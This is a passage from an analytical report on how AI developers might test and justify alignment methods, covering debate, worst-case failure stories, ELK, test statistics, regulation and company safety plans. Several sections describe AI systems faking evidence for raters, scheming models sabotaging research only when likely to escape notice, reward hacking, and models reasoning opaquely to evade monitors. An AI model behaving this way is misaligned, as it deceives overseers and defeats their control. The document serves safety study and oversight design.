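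### A test programme for a safety plan

A developer that plans to use debate to check an AI agent's research could commit to the following programme. The details are a proposal, and the developer would have to set its own limits before seeing any results.

| When | What the developer does | Result that stops the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing debate | Non-experts at several levels of knowledge judge the agent's answers with and without debate, and experts grade them | Judges with debate do no better than accepting every answer, or the benefit vanishes as questions get harder |
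| Before using each new model | Judges record verdicts on research questions whose results appeared after the model's training data ended | Verdicts are no more accurate than a simple rule, such as predicting the best earlier result |
| Before using each new model | An outside team hides mistakes, omissions and shared false assumptions in some of the research and leaves the rest clean | The catch rate for any one kind of flaw, or the false alarm rate, breaches its limit |
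| During use | The same team slips new flaws into ordinary work | Judges catch clearly fewer than in the formal test |
| During use | Specialists rule out answers to questions nobody can settle, and software looks for contradictions | Estimated accuracy falls below its limit, or contradictions alone prove too many errors |

The developer would need new questions and new flaws for each round, because models can learn from published ones. It should also report how many versions of the method it tried and run a new test on the version it chose, since the best of several scores is partly luck.

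A developer whose method passes every test still has to extrapolate. Suppose judges using debate catch 94% of planted flaws in one model's research, 92% in its successor's and 89% in the next one's. Continuing the trend might suggest about 85% for the model after that. But the rate could also fall to 50% if that model is the first to use arguments that no judge can follow. The developer can shorten the extrapolation by taking smaller steps between models, and it can look for a theory that explains why the method works and when it should stop working. It cannot measure the result in advance, because the tests require somebody to know at least part of the answer, and the developer most needs the method for problems where nobody does.

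## Worst-case and empirical standards for accepting a method

Once the tests are finished, a reviewer has to decide whether the results justify using the method on an untested model. Under an empirical standard, the reviewer accepts a method because it has worked on real models, and rechecks it as capabilities grow. Under a worst-case standard, the reviewer accepts it only if nobody can find a plausible way for it to fail, or if a proof rules failure out. A method can pass one standard and fail the other. Training on human feedback, for example, can pass the empirical standard because companies have used it for many products, but it fails the worst-case standard because a few sentences are enough to describe how it could go badly wrong.

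### Looking for a story of failure

Paul Christiano described the worst-case approach in *My research methodology* (2021). He wants to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He proposes a training method, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces such a system. The story only has to be consistent with what he knows about the world, even if it is unlikely. If he finds such a story, he changes the method or looks for a new one. He also rejects a method if it would leave its users unable to compete with developers who ignore the problem.

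Christiano's story of how human feedback could fail starts with a model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI system carries out the plan with the best rating. If the model understands the world better than the raters do, some plans may involve gathering resources in ways the raters can't see and using them to fake what the cameras show. The faked video can look better than any real outcome, so the system chooses one of those plans. Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually but far from certain, and that was enough reason for him to keep looking for another method.

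Failure stories can also turn out to be wrong. In one, an AI system simulated the world in such fine physical detail that people could not find familiar objects in the simulation. Christiano dropped this version when he noticed that a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. A more modest version, in which the system uses concepts that people don't have, still seemed possible.

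He thought this high bar might be practical, partly because thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than finding out by experiment how it behaves. He also argued that if no one can find a failure story for a method, it should work even if future AI looks very different. He put the chance of finding such a method at 25–50%. At best, he expected convincing arguments and some years of unsuccessful attempts to find a failure story, not a proof of safety. A reviewer who applies this standard should therefore ask whether capable people outside the company have tried to break the method, and whether they had enough time.

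### The guarded diamond

ARC used this approach on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which it framed as a game between a builder, who proposes training methods, and a breaker, who looks for counterexamples. In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a component called the reporter answers questions about the diamond. The builder wants a reporter that says what the system knows. The breaker tries to show that training could instead produce a human simulator, a reporter that says what a person watching the vault's camera footage would believe.

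The builder first suggests training the reporter on scenes that people fully understand, but a human simulator would pass that training too.

The builder then has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and label the footage truthfully. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90, so a reporter that imitates the observer gives wrong answers in training. But the breaker points out that the reporter could imitate a more thorough observer, who checks all 100. It would answer correctly in training and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

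Next, the builder uses AI assistants to teach people that physics. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that debate and similar methods work perfectly. The breaker answers that training a network to predict well may take far less computing power than discovering the same facts in a form people can understand. A developer that insisted on understanding everything could therefore fall far behind its competitors.

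Finally, the builder searches directly for the model of the world that lets people make the best predictions. The breaker replies that the best model might contain no concept of a diamond or a robber, so people could use it to predict footage but not to tell whether the diamond was safe.

In December 2021, ARC hoped to make significant progress within a year, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) gives the clearest result on why it is hard. It covers training that rewards a model only for its behaviour and does not distinguish between models that behave equally well. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a pattern that the model can learn, every model that earns the highest possible reward will imitate the evaluator instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes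 no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, such training may still produce an imitator.

The second result rules out a guarantee of honesty, but does not show that dishonesty is likely. The theorem would still hold if training produced an honest model 99 times in 100. It does not cover training that uses evidence about a model's internals to prefer one well-behaved model over another. It also assumes that people and the model share concepts, which avoids the builder's last difficulty. The result is enough to reject feedback on behaviour as a complete method under a worst-case standard, but a reviewer using an empirical standard would want to know how often training produces imitators in practice.

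### The case for iterating on real models

People who prefer to iterate on real models object that imagined failures may never occur. Christiano conceded that the networks in his imagined failures learn something much simpler than real ones do, such as a set of logical axioms, but replied that a method that fails on simple reasoning will probably fail on complicated reasoning too. That is a reasonable guess, but a developer that rejects a method because of an imagined failure could lose a method that would have worked.

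Theory has also produced few methods that developers can use. Human feedback, probes and the training that reduced ten known failures in Anthropic's 2026 experiments all took their present form through repeated trials on real models. Debate has had a theory since 2018 but has no documented use in production at a leading company, and eliciting latent knowledge remains unsolved. Christiano himself thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. He wanted theoretical and empirical work to proceed in parallel, and expected the empirical work to end up far larger even if theory succeeded.

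The two kinds of work have sometimes helped each other. Researchers discovered obfuscated arguments while running debates between people, and theorists then designed a protocol to deal with them.

The main argument for iteration is that each generation of models gives information about the next. This is why Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind favours advancing in small steps. A theorist might not have predicted the failures that OpenAI's staff found in its long-task model in 2026, and the company could respond to them without one.

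### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a method has a fixed but unknown chance p of failing in each trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So

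p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million trials without a failure. If each trial is an hour of work by an AI agent, a thousand copies running in parallel would take about four months. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need about 4.7 million trials in total.

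The calculation also assumes that somebody recognises every failure. If reviewers notice only a share c of failures, a record with none gives a bound of

3/(cn)

If reviewers catch only 60% of failures, the number of trials needed rises from three million to five million. No number of trials can provide evidence about a kind of failure that reviewers never notice.

The trials must be independent too. A developer might run 3,000 scenarios 1,000 times each and count three million trials. But if the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the developer has 3,000 independent trials and can claim only that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

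Even a perfect record applies only to situations like those in the tests. Let u be the share of real use that is unlike any test. The model might fail every time in those situations, so the overall bound is

(1 − u) × 3/n + u

If the tests don't represent 0.1% of real use, three million trials without a failure bound the overall failure rate at about one in 1,000, and more tests of the same kind will hardly lower that bound. If a model can tell tests from real use, the unrepresented share could be close to 100%.

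Developers can reduce the number of trials they need by combining safeguards. Suppose 30,000 trials without a failure show that a method fails less than once in 10,000, and a monitor catches all of 300 planted failures, which suggests that it misses fewer than 1%. If the two are independent, fewer than about one in a million actions should be both harmful and unnoticed. Testing for that rate directly would take about three million trials. But the developer can't rely on the smaller number if the monitor tends to miss the failures that the method leaves behind, as it might if a model had learned to fool both.

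### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

In later work, ARC tries to estimate the probability of rare failures without waiting for them to occur. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If each has a one-in-a-million chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing this once by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating each condition's probability separately takes about three million. If the conditions always occurred together, however, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. The estimate therefore depends on understanding how the conditions are related inside the network.

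ARC calls such reasoning a heuristic argument. It gives a best estimate without a proof, often by treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason they are related. An algorithm would read the explanation of a network's structure, so the explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. ARC wants the algorithm never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. If a model behaves well on 100 inputs, the algorithm can count those 100, but it needs a structural reason to predict good behaviour on the rest. A deceptive model therefore could not pass this evaluation just by behaving well in tests.

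*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by an ARC researcher, describes the plan to record structure as training adds it to a model, use that record to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and then train the model to lower the estimate. ARC's guiding conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that an algorithm that reasons from structure can always do at least as well as random sampling with the same computing power. ARC expects such algorithms to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

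So far, ARC has shown this for networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network. Their algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates, layer by layer, how the activations vary individually and together, without running any input through the network. They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a strict enough accuracy target, sampling needs more computation than the algorithm by a factor equal to the network's width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events being estimated became rarer, as safety estimates require.

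ARC is still far from being able to assess a real model. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms for random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, says existing methods break down as networks get deeper, and calls trained networks "remarkably hard". The ARC researcher admits that the team does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of learned structure. ARC has also done little work on realistic inputs or on defining what the model should be aligned to. A safety plan could name this research as a long-term hope, but a developer could not use it to approve a model today.

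### Where the two sides part

Both sides want evidence from real models, but they disagree largely about how informative that evidence will be, including whether failures will give warning. The failures that OpenAI's staff found in 2026 were visible, and the company could study them. ARC worried in 2021 that clear warnings might not come until the danger was very close. A method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could stop working soon after they gain that ability.

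The choice of standard also depends on whether people can survive the first serious failure. If an agent deletes a company's files, the company can restore a backup and improve the agent's training, but if a system takes control of its own data centre, there may be nobody able to correct it. A developer can make early failures more survivable by limiting what a system can reach, so an empirical standard is easier to defend for a system in a sealed environment than for one with broad access.

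The two sides also disagree about whether behaviour changes abruptly as capability grows. It could do so even if capability grows smoothly. Suppose a scheming model sabotages research only when it has at least a 95% chance of escaping notice, and over four generations that chance rises from 60% to 75%, 88% and 96%. Testers see no sabotage in the first three generations and might conclude that the method works, but the fourth commits sabotage whenever it can. The developer would have had some warning if it had also measured how well each generation could hide sabotage when told to.

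This example assumes that the earlier models were already scheming and could judge their chances accurately. Less capable models might misjudge their chances and get caught, as supporters of iteration would expect. But capability can jump between generations. For example, models' ability to solve mathematics problems without written working jumped with GPT-6 Astra. A reviewer should therefore want evidence that the ability a method depends on has been changing slowly.

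### Risk estimates and the MIRI argument

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer of MIRI examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They argue that the companies write as if any risk they have not addressed must be small. None of the frameworks stated how much remaining risk the company would accept, or gave a process for estimating that risk. Collman, Rogero and Brewer also asked for estimates of the chance that a company would fail to anticipate, detect or protect against a dangerous capability.

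Some invented figures show why this matters. If those chances were 5%, 5% and 10%, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 19%

Not every such failure would cause a catastrophe, but a framework that discusses only the dangers its authors have listed does not reveal this figure. Collman and colleagues compare the problem to crossing a minefield, where a walker has to avoid the mines a detector finds, improve the detector, and allow for the mines it still misses. They point out that Anthropic's policy left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand the danger well enough. In the same policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk.

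Some defenders of the frameworks see missed capabilities as an engineering problem that developers can address with more sensitive tests. Such tests help with capabilities somebody has thought of. Supporters of gradual development can add that small steps leave less room for surprises, so a developer doesn't need to foresee every danger years ahead. But a developer that relies on small steps should still estimate how likely a surprise is at the next one.

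A more basic objection is that any figure for unknown dangers would be a guess. Collman and colleagues reply that publishing guesses lets others criticise them, and that NASA often publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop. Barrett, Fox and colleagues similarly found that trying to estimate confidence improved a safety case.

The missing figures are a good reason to distrust a company's confidence, but they do not show that the risk is high. Collman and colleagues believe that superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, and that belief needs separate arguments. Companies have published more since 2025, including Anthropic's Risk Report, which relies heavily on evidence from existing models. A reviewer can ask the same questions about these newer documents.

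### Proofs whose assumptions people can test

A developer can combine the two standards by proving that a method works under certain assumptions, then testing the assumptions. Overman and Bayati did this for their method of restraining an agent. In each situation, the agent rates its possible actions, and weaker overseers rate them too. One action is a safe default, such as doing nothing. The system chooses the action a with the highest value of

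U(a) − λ × Δ(a)

where U is the agent's own rating and Δ measures how far the overseers' ratings of the action differ from their ratings of the default. The number λ sets how cautious the system is. After each action, it changes according to

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

where the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate that the developer will accept, and η controls the speed of adjustment. With α at 1% and η at 1, a violation raises λ by 0.99 and a safe action lowers it by 0.01, so it takes 99 safe actions to undo the caution added by one violation.

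Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate will not exceed α, even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that the system falls back on a safe default when it is cautious enough. In their tests on programming tasks and text games, violation rates came close to the chosen targets. But the system has to observe each violation afterwards to adjust λ, so it cannot do this on work where nobody can recognise a violation. The guarantee also covers only the average violation rate, so a single catastrophic action could still occur. And if every overseer rates a harmful action the same as the default, Δ is zero and the action is not penalised, however cautious the system is.

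The proofs for debate have a similar form, as does the UK institute's debate-based safety case. An assumption can be much easier to test than the conclusion it supports. To show directly that an agent's answers are wrong less than once in a million, a developer would need three million answers that somebody could grade. A proof might require people to judge certain small questions correctly 99% of the time, which about 300 trials without an error could support. But because debaters may learn to steer towards questions that people get wrong, the developer would have to test people on questions chosen by a capable opponent, and repeat the test with each new model.

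A proof can't make its conclusion more certain than its assumptions. If a reviewer is 95% sure that all the assumptions hold, and the proof shows that failure is then a one-in-a-million event, there is still up to a 5% chance that the guarantee does not apply. But the developer can use the proof to decide what to measure. Christiano said he would be thrilled if an alignment method came to depend on a few clearly defined quantities that researchers could track as models grew. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is likewise most hopeful about automating research that people can check through experiments, formal methods or both.

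How much a reviewer should demand depends on what happens if the method fails. For an agent whose mistakes people can notice and undo, a good record on real models and a plan for retesting may be enough. For a system that could cause irreversible harm on work that nobody can evaluate, the developer should also show why the record will carry over to the new model. It should give outside experts time to look for ways the method could fail, and answer each plausible one with a proof, a test of the assumption it contradicts, or a restriction that makes the failure survivable. If the developer can't answer one, the reviewer should not approve that use, however many clean trials the developer has run.

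## What rules require and what developers' plans say

An outside reviewer can block a system only if a law or the developer gives them that power. California and the European Union already require large developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks, and a bill in the US Congress would extend that duty nationwide and add outside checks. A developer could comply with all three without naming an alignment method that still works where human evaluation fails.

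### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, choose safeguards, decide whether to deploy a model and respond to incidents. The framework must also cover models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. A developer can comply by describing its thresholds, tests and monitoring, without explaining why any of them would work on a model whose output its staff cannot judge.

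The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply, and its safety chapter lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable and describing the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If the justification depends on people judging the model's answers, the report should say that it would no longer hold once people cannot judge them. But the code does not require signatories to propose a method to use beyond that point. It gives examples of safeguards, such as making a model's written reasoning transparent, and leaves the choice to the developer.

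OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with both sets of rules. It applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases" to internal models that might circumvent oversight. OpenAI describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and says it includes internal practices that go beyond current law. Neither set of rules requires OpenAI to publish its method for aligning models that people cannot evaluate, if it has one.

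### The bill before Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such an incident could involve a model evading its developer's control. Large developers would have to publish a framework covering much the same subjects as California's. They would also have to hire an auditor each year to check whether they had followed it, but a vague framework would make that audit easy to pass.

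The bill would require more of the largest companies. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. To get a licence, a verifier would have to explain how its tests would keep pace with the technology, and the government would have to revoke the licence if those tests became obsolete. The bill would therefore require verifiers, but not developers, to have methods that keep working as models improve. A verifier that could not tell whether a superhuman model was safe would have to report that limitation, and might demand an alignment method before calling the safeguards adequate.

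The standard for adequacy is fairly loose, however. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. A model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion, could pass if its expected benefits were worth $20 billion. Wasil and colleagues proposed limiting the probability of catastrophe regardless of the benefits.

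Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception shows materially increased risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The requirement would help regulators learn from deception that somebody notices, but a developer can't report deception that has fooled its reviewers.

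The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development or use after finding that it posed a present or impending catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the developer requested a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Bearing the burden of proof is a disadvantage when nobody can evaluate a model's work, and this bill would put that burden on the government, whereas affirmative safety would put it on the developer.

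Rep. Trahan's office adds that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The office names the California law as a target, along with laws in New York and Illinois. States would probably be unable to require developers to publish an alignment method. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In the Senate, bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

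### Amodei's principles and a reply

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed five principles: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors, and pacing the frontier. The next day, Lifland (2026) quoted much of the detail and responded for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

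Amodei proposes requiring companies to assess risks, including alignment risks, whenever they start training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside the companies. The government could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk. These rules would involve outsiders earlier than most existing rules do, but companies would still report on alignment without having to name a method for achieving it.

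The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a significantly more capable model could not help improve future frontier models. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version. Reviewers could use the time for planted-error tests or comprehension audits. The wait would help if reviewers were missing errors because of haste, but much less if they could not follow the work however long they studied it.

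Lifland supports the first three principles and finds the waiting period promising but too short. The AI Futures Project modelled a 60- to 90-day wait that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model. In its median projection, this wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day version delayed it by about two weeks, though Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. A two-month delay is useful for testing a known method but probably not for discovering a new one.

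They disagree mainly about how soon anyone will know how to align superintelligence. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" and rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Lifland doubts that developers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up safety research. He calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous", and he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei could answer part of this objection by publishing what evidence would convince Anthropic to stop, because its promise is hard to check otherwise.

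Lifland also thinks disputes over whether to block a model are unavoidable, given the state of risk assessment. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he thinks this is better than trusting the companies. But a regulator would face the same hard-to-supervise decision as the developer, probably with less information. This is one reason to prefer rules based on something officials can measure. The AI Futures Project favours limits on the computing power that companies devote to AI research, while Amodei would block models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

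### Anthropic

Anthropic's position is spread over several documents. *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, warned that people might be unable to give advanced models enough good feedback. It proposed several lines of research in response, including scalable oversight, interpretability and the study of how models generalise. It also considered scenarios in which alignment was easy, hard or practically impossible. In the last case, the company would gather evidence that safety techniques could not work and raise the alarm. Anthropic acknowledged that signs of this scenario might be sudden and hard to spot. It would therefore assume that it could be in this scenario until it had enough evidence to the contrary, but it did not specify how much would be enough.

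Anthropic published its Frontier Safety Roadmap with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are not binding, so Anthropic has not committed to stop anything if it misses one.

The Risk Reports give outsiders much more to examine. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the August edition is 186 pages long. It treats misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and weapons as separate threats, and makes its most formal argument about misalignment. Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" in February to "low". It also disclosed Model 2, an internal model that is more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and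 that Anthropic has no plans to release.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low", but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. When models score near the top of a test, it can no longer measure how much more capable each new model is. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this, but the rating now depends more on other evidence and on judgement. A plan should therefore specify what would replace a saturated test and whether development would wait for the replacement.

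The report also disclosed a lapse in protection against misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The lapse involved misuse rather than alignment, but a monitor for misaligned behaviour could have the same kind of gap. A developer could find such gaps by planting test cases in every channel its safeguards are supposed to cover. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the disclosures alarming but was impressed that Anthropic had made them voluntarily.

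Outsiders have examined parts of Anthropic's argument in detail. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed the February report using public and private evidence, including material from METR's earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report. For the earlier review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and supplied a draft of its own internal review. METR complained then that Anthropic had named no signs of dangerous goals. That complaint matters just as much for the Risk Reports, because readers need to know what evidence would raise a rating from "low" to a level at which the company would stop.

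Some of the assumptions behind the ratings may not last. Anthropic's February report included an appendix on its models' limited ability to reason opaquely, meaning without writing their reasoning down. By December, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that frontier models were getting much better at this. Because Anthropic had published its assumption, a reviewer could ask whether it still held and what would happen to the rating if it didn't.

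Anthropic's agents have reduced ten known failures in small models and largely repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, so the company has a method for some alignment work. It has not shown that these results extend to judging whether a superhuman model is safe. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. This is an argument about control, and it depends on the safeguards catching what people would miss.

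### OpenAI

In August, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. That month, Sam Altman described the company's unreleased models as showing "various degrees of misalignment", Axios reported. Under the framework's April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

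OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft or a reactor.

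A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines in detail. They cover three layers of protection:

- **Alignment training.** AI agents find and repair training environments in which a model could earn a high score by cheating. People and software review the training data, and staff adjust the graders. OpenAI also tracks whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test.
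- **Containment.** Several layers of security surround the model, and testers keep trying to break through them. OpenAI stores records of what its agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** Monitors look for known kinds of misaligned behaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert by its deadline, the training run pauses automatically.

Before a run goes ahead, another staff member looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk independently, and writes up the results in a dissent report. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run immediately. According to 卜, the company was still implementing these practices.

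The dissent report resembles the opposing "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed, though they wanted independent experts to write it and OpenAI uses its own staff. The automatic pause is also unusually concrete. But nearly all of these measures depend on somebody recognising a problem. An agent or a person must notice that a training environment rewards cheating before it can be repaired, and monitors built for known misbehaviour may miss unfamiliar kinds. The guidelines, as 卜 describes them, do not cover what reviewers should do if they cannot follow the safety case. OpenAI could partly fix this by requiring a veto whenever a reviewer does not understand a step on which safety depends.

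OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, adds more on containment. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and release, with alignment testing during internal use and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. Frontier training now runs without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and operators can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Stopping a model quickly makes some failures survivable, which strengthens the case for learning from trials on real models. It doesn't help if a model produces flawed research that looks sound and people act on it months later.

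OpenAI discusses the limit of human evaluation most fully in its proposal for shared limits on superintelligence, but it doesn't set a threshold. Beyond that limit, it mainly hopes to rely on the automated AI researcher it wants by March 2028. The September guidelines could govern how OpenAI trains that researcher, but they include no method for checking its conclusions about alignment once people can no longer understand those conclusions.

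### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has given the fullest account of a method, called amplified oversight, which Shah and colleagues proposed in April 2025. They want people assisted by AI to judge a system's output about as well as someone who understood all the reasons behind it and had plenty of time to consider them. Debate is one way to achieve this, and the company would train its models on the resulting judgements.

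In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested part of this approach by having weaker language models judge debates between stronger ones. The judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge had the same information but was less capable, that comparison gave mixed results. Supervising a superhuman system is more like this last case, so the evidence for debate was weakest in the situation where Google DeepMind would most need it.

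The February 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework also suggested monitoring models' written reasoning as an initial defence against deception. It said that further safeguards might be necessary once models could reason effectively in ways nobody could monitor, and that developing them was still a matter for research. The framework was candid and fairly specific about this limit, but it named no replacement. Finding one has become more urgent now that Gemini 4 Argon has proved harder to monitor than earlier models.

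The paper's main omission, as Shah's critics have already pointed out, is what Google DeepMind would do if amplified oversight failed. Readers can identify the method and study its assumptions, but they can't tell which result would make the company abandon the method or stop building more capable models.

### Other developers

Other companies have published less. Meta's February 2025 framework focused on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and included no method for aligning a superhuman system. xAI's August 2025 framework did address loss of control, partly through MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when it has a reason to lie. xAI said it would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on this test. Outsiders can check whether a model meets that threshold, but a model could meet it while lying in 49% of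 the test's cases. People also designed the test's situations and can interpret them, so a good score would be little evidence of honesty in work that people cannot judge.

### The AI 2040 roadmap

The most explicit plan is the *AI 2040* scenario from the AI Futures Project, which does not build these systems. The scenario names the methods developers would use and the point at which they would pause. Its alignment roadmap adds notes on which decisions should change if events go differently.

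The plan also includes a fallback in case the necessary international agreement does not happen. Lifland writes that the United States would then resume development as slowly as it can without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. That would leave less time to make the methods work, but readers at least know that the plan would change and why.

The roadmap is a very rough draft, and none of its methods has yet worked on a superhuman system. Its writers also don't have to carry it out, pay for it or explain a delay to investors. A company would find it harder to be this explicit, but it could still follow the roadmap's format and state, for each assumption that might fail, what it would do instead.

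The table compares the most relevant answer from each organisation. Older documents may not describe current practices, because companies can change what they do without publishing a new plan.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where human evaluation ends | Expects useful feedback to run short, but sets no level (*Core Views*, March 2023) | Proposes limits tied to monitoring, but sets no threshold (shared-limits proposal, November 2026) | Identifies reasoning that nobody can monitor as a point needing new safeguards (Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025) | Pauses once AI outperforms top experts (*AI 2040*, 2026) |
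| Method named | Scalable oversight, interpretability and others (*Core Views*, March 2023) | AI systems that do alignment research (*Research acceleration*, September 2026) | Amplified oversight (technical approach, April 2025) | Interpretability, better data and redesigned training (*AI 2040*, 2026) |
| Description | Outlines several research directions (*Core Views*, March 2023) | Details checks on training, not on automated alignment research (safety-case guidelines, September 2026) | Explains the method and its supporting defences (technical approach, April 2025) | Gives a very rough draft (alignment roadmap, 2026) |
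| Tests | Agents reduced ten known failures (automated-research experiments, August 2026) | Measured success on delegated research, not on alignment specifically (task estimates, November 2026) | Debate had mixed results when judges were less capable (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) | Proposes teams of attackers (*AI 2040*, 2026) |
| Response to failure | Would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, with no stated trigger (Amodei's essay, November 2026) | Pauses training after an unanswered priority alert (safety-case guidelines, September 2026) | Expects to need further safeguards, not yet developed (Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025) | Notes alternative decisions (alignment roadmap, 2026) |

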